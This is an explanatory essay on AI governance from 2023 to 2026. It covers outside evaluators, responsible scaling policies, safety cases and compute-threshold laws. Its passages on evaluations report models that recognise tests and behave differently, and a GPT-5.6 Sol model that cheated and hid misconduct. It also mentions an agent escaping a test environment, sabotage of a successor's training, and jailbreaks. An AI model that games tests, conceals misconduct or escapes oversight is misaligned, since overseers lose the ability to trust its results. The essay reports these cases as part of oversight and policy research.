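METR also worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text it published. METR said in a footnote that it had an informal understanding that the review was only for confidential material, that it had changed no conclusions or tone as a result, and that it could freely publish anything that relied only on public information. Sato, a METR employee, gave a similar account of the GPT-5 report, which left out material including longer extracts of the model's reasoning and details of an "assurance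 checklist".

There is no particular reason to doubt them. But METR admits that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as robust oversight. It defends the arrangement by arguing that evaluators and companies can more easily work out how to test models before their relationship becomes formal.

Evaluators also depend on companies for access to their next models. METR doesn't need developers' money, having raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, but a developer can still refuse it access. METR (2026) nonetheless publicly criticised the reasoning in several parts of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4.6, although it agreed that the overall risk was very low. Anthropic has proposed a law that would require large developers to hire an independent evaluator. The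 Decoder reports that the plan includes a system for rating and assigning evaluators, so that companies can't choose the most lenient one.

Donor funding draws a different complaint. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics had attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose members have long worried about AI.

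### Models that recognise a test

In 2023, Barnes described how a model might notice that it was being tested and give whatever answers would get it rewarded or released. The problem was mostly hypothetical then, but by 2026 it was affecting real assessments. METR disagreed with Anthropic over Claude Opus 4.6 mainly because it thought the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the company's alignment tests, which had missed some minor misbehaviour that METR noticed.

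Reading a model's reasoning helps outside testers, if the developer allows it. When Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute studied whether four models could tell tests from real use, they had the full reasoning of the three Anthropic models but not of OpenAI's GPT-5. Even full access to the reasoning may soon not be enough. In August 2026 the nonprofit lab Transluce reported that models behave slightly differently depending on who they appear to be talking to, and answer employees of AI companies more cautiously. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones do not.

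Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, thinks auditors need to sample a model's behavior when it has no cues that it is being observed. Steinhardt objects that random samples of real use would not let anyone anticipate new problems. Both are probably right, so evaluators need staged tests as well as records of real use.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and hid misconduct in fairly obvious ways, and OpenAI caught it and told METR. METR found this reassuring, since OpenAI would presumably catch something worse too. METR might worry more if a later model behaved much better, because training could have taught it to avoid detection. This argument is reasonable, but it makes a clean result hard for evaluators to interpret, since the model could be either safer or better at hiding misconduct. METR argues that a traditional test before release cannot settle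 the question and that evaluators need deep access to a company's internal systems.

### Evaluators inside companies

METR had already begun to get some of that access. For a 2025 review (METR, 2025), Anthropic gave it unredacted internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. A similar exercise at OpenAI followed in October, with a colleague from the nonprofit Redwood Research.

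In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called on the industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to slow the improvement of its models. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside each company to check that it kept its safety commitments. At Anthropic, they would have access similar to that of the company's own risk teams and could publish their findings. Amodei conceded that Anthropic's published reports, however long, had a basic weakness: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, highlighted that line as an admission that a long report can still be incomplete.

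OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar pledge the same day, and Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft soon voiced support for the idea. OpenAI also backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House proposal that would require embedded evaluators, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). METR had tried a version of the practice months earlier, and the executives added the promise of standing access.

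Critics immediately questioned the independence of evaluators who had a desk and a staff badge at the company. Chiodo expected auditors to make friends there and find it harder to criticise the company. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Both also disliked Anthropic's right to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material. Amodei had ruled out redacting a finding merely because it was unfavourable, but Edwards still expected redaction decisions to be political and commercial.

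Many evaluators accepted the offer in principle and tried to set the terms. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September, has more than 100 signatories, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and staff of METR, Transluce and GovAI, all signing in a personal capacity. It sets five conditions:

1. Evaluators control what they write, disclose conflicts of interest, and take no payment that depends on their findings. AI companies do not own or govern them.
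2. Each company brings in several organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree.
3. Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company may redact only to protect certain interests, such as security and intellectual property, and only within a time limit.
4. Companies do not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering results, and evaluators' funding is secure even if they produce them.
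5. Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, including private conversations with staff.

The third condition would rule out the kind of open-ended approval OpenAI had over the GPT-5.6 Sol report. The fifth partly addresses another of Chiodo's complaints, that a million documents are useless to an auditor who can't talk to people. The conditions do less about friendships at the office, though having several organisations present might help. Many of the signatories run groups that could be hired for this work, so they stand to gain from more of it, though not obviously from such strict terms.

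None of the five conditions gives evaluators the power to stop a release. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who signed the letter, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers alone cannot change companies' behaviour. She wanted measurement standards, channels for reporting failed checks to outsiders and a duty to fix the faults.

OpenAI's first steps were smaller than Altman's pledge. On 22 September the company said it would let outside groups assess models during training, but Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* that it named no partner and set no terms of access. On 16 November it signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. The industry commentator Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good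 Evaluators* but pointed out that they would not have the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under a White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge.

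## 2023 to 2026: commitments that tie safeguards to capabilities

The companies that made the White House commitments of July 2023 did not promise any specific action if testing showed that a model was dangerous. That year METR and Holden Karnofsky developed the if-then commitment to specify such actions in advance. METR called a policy made up of these commitments a responsible scaling policy (RSP). "Scaling" here means making a model more capable by any method, including better prompts and tools as well as bigger training runs.

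### How an if-then commitment works

In his 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, Karnofsky built up one such commitment in detail, about chemical and biological weapons. The full mechanism has six parts:

1. A threat model describes how the harm would come about. In this case, an AI model takes the place of an expert adviser, so that far more people can make a weapon of mass destruction.
2. A capability threshold marks the point at which the threat becomes serious. Karnofsky's threshold is a model that can coach malicious users well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing such a weapon.
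3. Tests estimate how close a model is to the threshold, with a buffer so that the developer acts early.
4. Required safeguards apply from then on. Even determined users must reliably fail to get the advice, and terrorists must be very unlikely to obtain the model's weights (its parameters).
5. If the safeguards are not ready, the developer delays. It does not release or even store such a model, which probably means pausing development at the first warning signs.
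6. METR's proposal adds an escape clause, which lets a developer carry on if its competitors will not stop.

Both safeguards are necessary. Companies train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users can often get round this with a jailbreak, a pattern of dialogue that makes the model break its rules. Even a model that nobody could jailbreak would be unsafe if someone stole the weights, because the thief could train the refusals away. For the same reason, a developer could not publish the weights of a model that had reached the threshold.

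The escape clause addresses the worry that careless companies will overtake cautious ones that slow down. Under METR's wording, a developer could continue if it thought its rivals' progress posed an unacceptable risk and it had tried everything else, including lobbying hard for regulation. But it would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using the clause and that its work was no longer safe.

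METR hoped to appeal to people who disagreed about how dangerous AI was. Those who expected dangerous models soon could expect strict measures soon, while those who thought the worry was premature would be agreeing to little more than some tests. The compromise depended on tests that could show which side was right, and METR warned that people might fail to build tests that caught the danger early without constant false alarms.

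### From METR's proposal to the Seoul commitments

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind on 19 September 2023, a week before METR posted its proposal. But METR's private consultations had come first, and Karnofsky has said that he worked with METR that year to develop and pitch the idea. METR credits much of the content to Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, and thanks Karnofsky and Chris Painter for help with the framing and language. These accounts come from people with a stake in who gets credit, but they fit the dates, and Anthropic's policy had the same basic design as METR's proposal. METR and its collaborators therefore probably deserve most of the credit for the general idea, and Anthropic for turning it into a working policy.

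OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. In its review of the policy, Anthropic (2026) claims that it encouraged both companies and that they acted "within a few months", although Google DeepMind took longer than that suggests. METR was promoting the same idea at the time, so it is hard to tell how much Anthropic's example influenced them.

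Karnofsky's primer compares the three companies' texts as they stood in 2024. The table compares them with three of the five components METR had asked for.

| METR's component | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on capability | A model that substantially raises the risk of deliberate catastrophe, starting with biological weapons | "High" and "critical" levels in four categories of risk | "Critical capability levels" |
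| Protections | Detailed for the next level of capability, largely undefined beyond it | Protection of the weights from the "high" level | A range of options, with the choice made case by case |
| Response if protections are missing | Pause release and development as needed | No release above "medium" and no further development above "high", after taking safeguards into account | Pause, or take other steps such as more precise tests |

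Google DeepMind kept the most discretion, since it had not yet specified which safeguards would apply to which capability. Another of METR's components was evaluation. Anthropic at first promised a full round of tests at least every three months, but later changed the interval to six months because the shorter one had led its teams to prioritize frequent tests over good ones. METR's last component was accountability, including ways for outsiders to check that a company was keeping its commitments. Anthropic appointed an officer to oversee its policy, but outside review of its risk assessments was still experimental in 2026.

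At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks of this kind before the next summit, in France in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. This made the if-then commitment a public pledge, but each company chose its own thresholds and nobody could enforce the promise. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of GovAI, counted 12 companies with such frameworks in early 2026, including Anthropic. By that count, at least four of the sixteen had not published one. By then California, New York and the EU had begun to require frameworks by law.

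### Anthropic reaches the biological weapons threshold

Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Its models started at ASL-2. The stricter ASL-3 safeguards were for models that could substantially help someone cause a catastrophe. Biological weapons were the first danger Anthropic tested for.

The company originally planned to rely on tests it had specified in advance. In October 2024, version 2.0 of the policy instead required the company to show that a model was still far enough from the threshold. The company had found that fixed tests could miss new risks or be more cautious than the relevant danger warranted.

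By 2025 Anthropic could no longer make that case for biology. Its models passed most of the quick, easy tests, so the results could not establish whether the risk was low or high. In May 2025 Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. It also supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but in February 2026 it described the results as ambiguous. By the time such trials finish, more powerful models are available.

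The main defence against misuse is a set of classifiers, programs that screen users' prompts and the model's answers and block dangerous material. Trusted users can get exemptions, and Anthropic pays outsiders to find jailbreaks. To protect the model's weights, Anthropic limited how fast data can leave its systems, which makes it harder to copy out something as large as a frontier model.

Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on the policy. He believes the company would not have become so resistant to jailbreaks without something very much like it. The work involved many teams with their own managers and priorities, and a published goal with the leadership's support made it harder for any of them to put the work off. He is less sure that the result justified the effort. The security half of ASL-3 also caused confusion, because employees disagreed about whether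 it was meant to stop a skilled insider with authorised access from stealing the weights. Karnofsky worries that the focus on weights took attention away from duller security work. His account is fairly credible because it includes the failures of a policy he helped design, although he gave it while explaining why Anthropic should replace that policy.

In this case, Anthropic put the safeguards in place without ever being sure that its model had the capabilities that required them, which the buffer was designed to allow. But this uncertainty also left Anthropic with little evidence to show a sceptical government or competitor, whereas METR's original plan had depended on developers being able to raise a convincing alarm.

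### Version 3.0 and the promise to pause

Anthropic had already loosened some parts of the policy. METR's other main example of a dangerous capability was autonomous replication, which it had tested for in GPT-4. In October 2024 Anthropic decided that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not call for ASL-3 safeguards, and made it a trigger for further testing instead. It also widened its escape clause. The 2023 version applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. Williams and Freund point out that from 2024 the clause applied if a competitor was passing, or about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

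Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, went much further. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ considerably for three of the four thresholds.

| A model that can... | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for every developer |
|---|---|---|
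| significantly help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapons | Keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| significantly help expert-backed teams make new weapons far more damaging than Covid-19 | Apply safeguards of ASL-3 strength to more kinds of use, and advise policymakers on detection and response | The same argument for well-resourced groups, probably with security strong enough to resist state-backed thieves |
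| speed up AI research so much that two years of progress at the 2018 to 2024 rate take one | Ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work, tests of the model's behaviour, and published reports with outside review | A strong argument that covers top-tier states, malicious insiders and the models themselves |

The fourth threshold concerns sabotage by a model that a company relies on heavily. Such a model might, for instance, interfere with the training of its successor. The list no longer includes radiological or nuclear weapons.

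Anthropic dropped the language that implied it would pause whenever it could not keep risks acceptable. It still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. With several developers close in capability and none of them open about their safeguards, it may never have to act on these promises.

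Anthropic replaced the general promise with two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public but non-binding goals, and Anthropic grades itself on them. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the overall danger from the company's models, including some used only internally, and explain why it decided to go ahead. An outside reviewer must examine a report if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has cut so much from the public version that readers can't judge the conclusions.

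Anthropic's main justification is that a pause by one company could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. It also doubted that it could meet the higher levels alone. RAND published a scale of security levels for model weights and says the highest, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, is currently impossible to achieve.

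Karnofsky led the rewrite and had been pushing for it since February 2025. Anthropic's leaders thought models had a reasonable chance of crossing the next capability thresholds within two years. He saw no way to defend against state-backed attackers by then without stopping, or nearly stopping, development. He thought declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would have badly damaged the company with little obvious public benefit. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he does not think Anthropic gave in to it.

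He also now believes that METR's escape clause rested on a mistaken assumption that there is a single line a company would cross early enough to avoid doing harm but late enough to convince other people of the danger. In practice there is a long grey zone in which a company can't show that its model is safe and can't persuade anyone that it is dangerous. He gives ASL-3 as an example. He expects that a company that paused alone in that zone would look alarmist and benefit its rivals.

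Karnofsky says that a voluntary pause was never a core aim. He wanted to push companies to build safeguards, to try out practices that regulators could later require, and to build agreement about the risks. In its 2023 text, METR included the escape clause and said that voluntary commitments would not be enough, which partly supports him. But METR also asked whether a developer was "prepared to pause", and Anthropic had called its policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Readers could reasonably take this language literally, and Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression.

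Williams and Freund, writing for themselves and not for GovAI, disliked version 3.0 at first but came to view it more favorably. They thought it made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They argued that a pause would have been a credible warning, and that a report admitting high risk while defending the release would not have the same effect. They also feared that other companies would weaken their own promises without adding any transparency, and noted that Anthropic still largely evaluates itself. In the new version's favor, they said that Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard and that no other developer explained its decisions about internal models in such a structured way. They concluded that it was better to be honest about the constraints than to leave in place a promise that Anthropic would not have followed.

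That conclusion is reasonable, but it weakens the case for the original idea. The commitment appears to have worked when compliance was manageable, and Anthropic removed the demanding part before having to meet it.

### Did the approach fail?

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, drew a much harsher lesson from version 3.0. In his view, people worried about AI in 2023 could either ask governments to slow it down immediately or ask companies and governments to agree to slow down later if certain dangers appeared. Most of the talent and money went into the second plan, including the growth of METR and Apollo. Habryka argued that this plan had produced neither clear thresholds nor binding consequences, and that the few who had tried it regretted it. He thought there had been more political support for direct measures, such as making developers liable for harm or halting data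 centre construction. He wanted people to go back to telling policymakers plainly that AI could threaten human survival.

Karnofsky agreed that political support for slowing AI was far weaker than he had hoped, and that some of the original hopes for these policies now looked untenable. But he thought this counted even more against campaigns for an immediate pause, which had achieved nothing he could see. Testing for dangers and adding safeguards to match had changed what companies did, and parts of this approach had entered California's law and the EU's code of practice. He also argued that a pause in 2023 would have meant losing years of useful safety research while preventing almost no risk, because the models of the time were too weak to be very dangerous.

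They also disagreed about how much talent had gone into the plan. Beth Barnes of METR said only two or three of its staff had come from full-time technical work on AI safety. Another participant listed more than a dozen who had been involved in the field for years, many in other kinds of role. Habryka withdrew part of his claim and lowered his estimate, saying the policy had driven perhaps 15% to 20% of Anthropic's work.

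Habryka is right about the delay. No law requires a company to stop when a model crosses a capability threshold, and the company that first promised to do so has mostly withdrawn that promise. He overstates the failure of the rest, since Anthropic put a real safeguard, ASL-3, in place under a published rule. His preferred alternative has not done better. California's governor vetoed a bill that included the liability he wanted, and a halt to data centres is still only a proposal. Neither man can show what would have happened if the effort had gone into the other approach.

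In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework after its model Astra came close to the "critical" level for cyberattacks. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached that level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model could, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The 2023 framework barred OpenAI from further developing a model that remained at the critical level after safeguards, but in 2026 the company treated the level mainly as a reason for stronger safeguards. When a company revises its rules just as a model approaches their limits, outsiders can't easily tell whether it has learned something useful about the danger or found the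 old rules inconvenient.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The method comes from safety engineering. Britain, for example, has required operators of offshore oil platforms to submit safety cases to a regulator since the early 1990s, following the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha platform that killed 167 people. The operator sets out what could go wrong, how it has dealt with each hazard and why the remaining risk is acceptable.

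The method appeals in AI because nobody has to specify years in advance which controls a future model will need. Anthropic drew on it in 2024, when it began to require a case that its models were far from the thresholds. By 2026 Anthropic had decided that fixed lists of controls for future models were too rigid, and version 3.0 replaced them with "strong arguments". Karnofsky compares the system he would want governments to enforce to that of the US Food and Drug Administration, where developers are free to choose how they show that their product is safe.

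The drawback of this flexibility is that making a vague argument is easier than passing a specific test. Anthropic admits that developers may have very different ideas of what good risk assessment looks like, and suggests that third parties should ultimately decide which arguments are adequate.

After a difficult summer, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September 2026. It calls for a safety case, or structured safety documentation, before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. This check would come much earlier than release, as Barnes had wanted in 2023. The company's first guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of model behavior that goes against the developers' intentions. By November, according to *Managing frontier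 AI risk*, OpenAI also required a review before a model moved from research to use by staff, and another before public release.

OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody predicted. Aircraft engineers have decades of data on metal fatigue, but AI developers have nothing comparable. OpenAI also wrote its own guidelines, whereas an oil company has to satisfy a regulator.

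### The statements of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for controlling the pace of AI. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers should agree on "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and that anyone who wants to pass a limit should first have to show that sufficient safeguards are in place. Downes (2026) quotes both principles in full in *People must remain in control of the future*.

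To measure progress, OpenAI favours perplexity, a standard score of how well a model predicts text. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ )

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th token before seeing it. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing between ten equally likely tokens. Lower scores are better.

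OpenAI's proposal looks like an if-then commitment, but several parts are missing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. It said only that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. The proposed measure, perplexity, is not based on a threat model either. A lower score suggests a more capable model, but it can't show whether that model could help someone make a weapon. Downes, a Canadian writer on education technology, thought the proposal amounted to saying that there were no limits. That is too dismissive, since a shared measure would at least let companies compare their models, but OpenAI has not yet proposed a specific limit.

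Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had already delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic wanted better security for the weights and better alignment before it began. No incident had prompted the decision.

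No published threshold had triggered the delay either. Version 3.0 would have required one if Anthropic had a clear lead, but Amodei wrote that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic had decided that the next model needed a higher standard than the company could meet at the time. OpenAI paused training and testing that September after an AI agent escaped from a test environment, so the most visible delays of 2026 came from an accident and an executive decision. Nine months earlier Anthropic had argued that slowing down alone could make the world less safe, so it evidently thought a short delay was worth the drawbacks. A policy that encourages staff to ask whether safeguards are ready may have made the decision easier, but there is no direct evidence of that.

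Amodei still opposes a full pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls it "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He wants legislation that includes risk assessments, audits and speed limits on AI that improves itself.

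In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), who works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, welcomes the essay but thinks it does not go nearly far enough. He argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants the US to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement.

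## 2023 to 2026: reporting duties triggered by training compute

If-then commitments depend on testing a model, which is possible only once it exists. In 2023 some researchers and officials wanted governments to learn about powerful models earlier, preferably before training began, and they settled on training compute as the trigger for reporting. By the end of that year a US executive order contained a compute threshold and EU negotiators had agreed on another.

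### What 10²⁶ operations means

By the rule of thumb C = 6ND, training compute (C) is six times the number of parameters (N) times the number of training tokens (D). The 6 arises because, for each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to produce a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with one trillion parameters and about 16.7 trillion training tokens therefore takes

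6 × 10¹² × 16.7 × 10¹² ≈ 10²⁶ operations.

A second method calculates training compute from hardware by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the share of that speed used, and the running time. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (March 2024), Jack Clark used it to estimate the cost of reaching the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations and the European threshold of 10²⁵. He assumed Nvidia H100 chips that could each do 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, ran at 40% efficiency and cost $2 an hour. On those assumptions, 10²⁶ operations take 34.7 million chip-hours and cost $69.4 million. Clark added 50% for bugs and failed runs, which gave $104 million for 10²⁶ and $10.4 million for 10²⁵. With 10,000 such chips, 10²⁶ operations would take about 145 days.

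The cost of training is part of the appeal of compute thresholds, because a university lab is unlikely to spend $100 million on one training run. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), by Heim and Koessler of GovAI, gives the fullest defence of the idea. They argue that compute is easy to calculate in advance and that cloud providers could check it without seeing a model's design. A developer also can't easily cut compute to avoid a rule, because the same methods would then produce a weaker model.

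Training compute is only loosely connected to danger. More compute reliably lowers a model's loss (the error in its predictions). Lower loss tends to bring more capabilities, and more capabilities tend to bring more risk. Each of these links is imperfect, and Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. But more direct measures, such as capability tests, come too late for a rule that applies before training.

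### From an appendix to an executive order

In 2020, Brundage and colleagues wanted auditors to have precise measurements of compute, and in 2021, Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to track large training runs. In March 2023, Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* described how a government might enforce a rule on such runs. Specialised chips would occasionally save a copy of the model's parameters for inspectors. Developers would keep enough information about each run to prove how they had arrived at those parameters, and authorities would monitor the chip supply chain to prevent anyone from secretly building up a large stock of chips.

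A few months later, *Frontier AI Regulation* (July 2023) gave 10²⁶ in an appendix as an example of a possible threshold. The paper, led by Markus Anderljung of GovAI, explicitly made no definite recommendation. It also suggested exempting models below "(say)" 10²⁶ so that small and academic developers could be sure the rules did not apply to them. A footnote put the compute cost at nearly $100 million or more.

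On 19 September 2023, Jeff Alstott of RAND proposed the same training compute threshold, 10²⁶ operations, to a US Senate subcommittee. In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023), he described this as several times more compute than had been used to train any earlier system. He also wanted operators to report computing clusters with more than about 10,000 advanced chips.

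President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It required companies to tell the government if they were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. They also had to report how they protected the model's weights and what their red-team tests had found. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³ operations.

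Anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report it. On Clark's figures, this is about 50,000 H100s, five times Alstott's suggestion. At full speed, such a cluster would reach 10²⁶ operations in less than 12 days. The per-second and total thresholds are easy to confuse. KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous*, for instance, describes 10²⁶ as operations per second, but it is the total for a training run.

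It is unclear who put 10²⁶ into the order. Alstott is the most likely person to have brought it to the White House, given his testimony and RAND's reported role in drafting the order. But he did not originate the figure, and officials could have taken it directly from *Frontier AI Regulation*. The source of the biological threshold is even harder to trace, because Alstott's testimony includes no similar threshold. Heim and Koessler were not sure that it made sense. Specialised biological tools need about a hundredth as much compute as general-purpose models, so many more people can afford to train them, and their abilities depend more on data quality.

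Shavit's verification system was not part of the order, which relied on companies to report honestly.

### RAND's part in the order

In December 2023 Brendan Bordelon of Politico reported that RAND had helped shape the order. A letter to RAND from Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), gives the fullest summary of the accounts, which agree that RAND contributed but disagree about how much it wrote. The letter cites Politico's finding that Alstott and other RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and worked particularly on Section 4, which contains the reporting duties. According to the letter, RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had said days before the signing that RAND was helping with the order. A spokesperson later described the help as initial recommendations for some provisions.

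RAND defended this as normal work for a think tank. Its spokesperson Jeffrey Hiday said that RAND researches important topics and shares the results, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023). Bordelon didn't think it especially unusual that Matheny and Alstott had gone to RAND straight from the Biden White House. He told Schreckinger (2023), in *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*, that the bigger issue was their links to effective altruism and the money RAND received from Open Philanthropy. Some RAND employees had raised similar worries at a meeting, and Bordelon had obtained a recording. RAND maintained that this funding did not influence the substance of its recommendations.

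In the same month that Biden signed the order, Open Philanthropy gave RAND $10.5 million to spend at Matheny's discretion. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation* (2023) says he used it for a training programme, RAND's graduate school, a centre for research on China and a fund for research on technology and security. The gift probably came too late to pay for much of the drafting. Open Philanthropy could still have had influence, since it already had a funding relationship with RAND, but the gift isn't evidence that a donor bought a clause in the order.

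Cruz's letter also claims that the order included all six of Alstott's recommendations. This is misleading, because the order covered roughly the same subjects but did not adopt all the measures he recommended. Alstott wanted the government to require good security for frontier models, and independent assessments that could hold back an unsafe one. The order required companies to report on their own security and their own tests. As Heim and Koessler point out, it did not require them to have the security or run the tests. Alstott also wanted compulsory screening of synthetic DNA, whereas the order relied mainly on conditions attached to federal research funding.

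Cruz was attacking the order and called the government's planned safety standards "woke" in his letter, so he had a reason to exaggerate RAND's role. But Politico's reporting and the match with Alstott's testimony are fairly strong evidence that RAND influenced Section 4. It is much less clear that the White House needed RAND to come up with a compute threshold. One of Biden's technology advisers, Ben Buchanan, had come from CSET, where people had studied AI and computing power for years. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) presents this as another example of Open Philanthropy's reach. Buchanan replied that he had answered only to the president and senior White House staff.

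### The EU's lower number

The EU needed a threshold because its negotiators wanted stricter rules for the most powerful general-purpose models than for the rest. *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown*, published by the nonprofit The Future Society in September 2023, had argued for such tiers. In November, Germany, France and Italy objected to binding rules and called for self-regulation through a code of conduct. According to Taylor Wessing, the Commission then proposed a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the duties.

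By 7 December 2023, the negotiators had provisionally agreed that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations would automatically count as "systemic", according to Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023). The threshold probably came from the Commission or from Spain, which held the Council presidency, since *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* says these two guided the agreement. Nobody seems to have published a calculation behind it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's own research centre, says only that the threshold was "likely" meant to capture the most advanced models of the time. Outsiders estimated that only a few models, including GPT-4, exceeded it.

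Some people wanted an even lower threshold. The day after the final deal, the law professor Philipp Hacker (2023) argued that even models trained with 10²⁴ operations posed safety and security risks that should not be left to company self-regulation.

The final Act presumes that a model above the compute threshold poses systemic risk. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, but can argue that the model poses no such risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, for example because many businesses use it, and can change the threshold as technology develops.

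### The order's revocation and the state laws

The order required the Commerce Department to turn the American reporting duty into a regular system. In September 2024, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would have required quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The revocation was somewhat foreseeable because the duty rested on one president's use of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law. The Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* had warned that a new administration or a court might end mandatory reporting.

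The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule issued a week before Trump took office in January 2025, also used a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations to identify the models it controlled. The Trump administration abandoned the framework that May.

In June 2026 Trump signed his own order on advanced AI. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) describes it as, on its face, a cybersecurity measure that has agencies evaluate advanced cyber capabilities. Third Way (2026), a centrist think tank, complained that presidents had created and scrapped the rules for frontier models several times since 2023 "simply by the stroke of a pen".

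By then, state legislators had taken up the compute threshold. California's SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it in 2024, but the state's 2025 law, SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act both use the same compute threshold.

| Rule | Threshold | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, general models | 10²⁶ operations | Revoked in January 2025 |
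| Executive Order 14110, biological models | 10²³ operations | Revoked in January 2025 |
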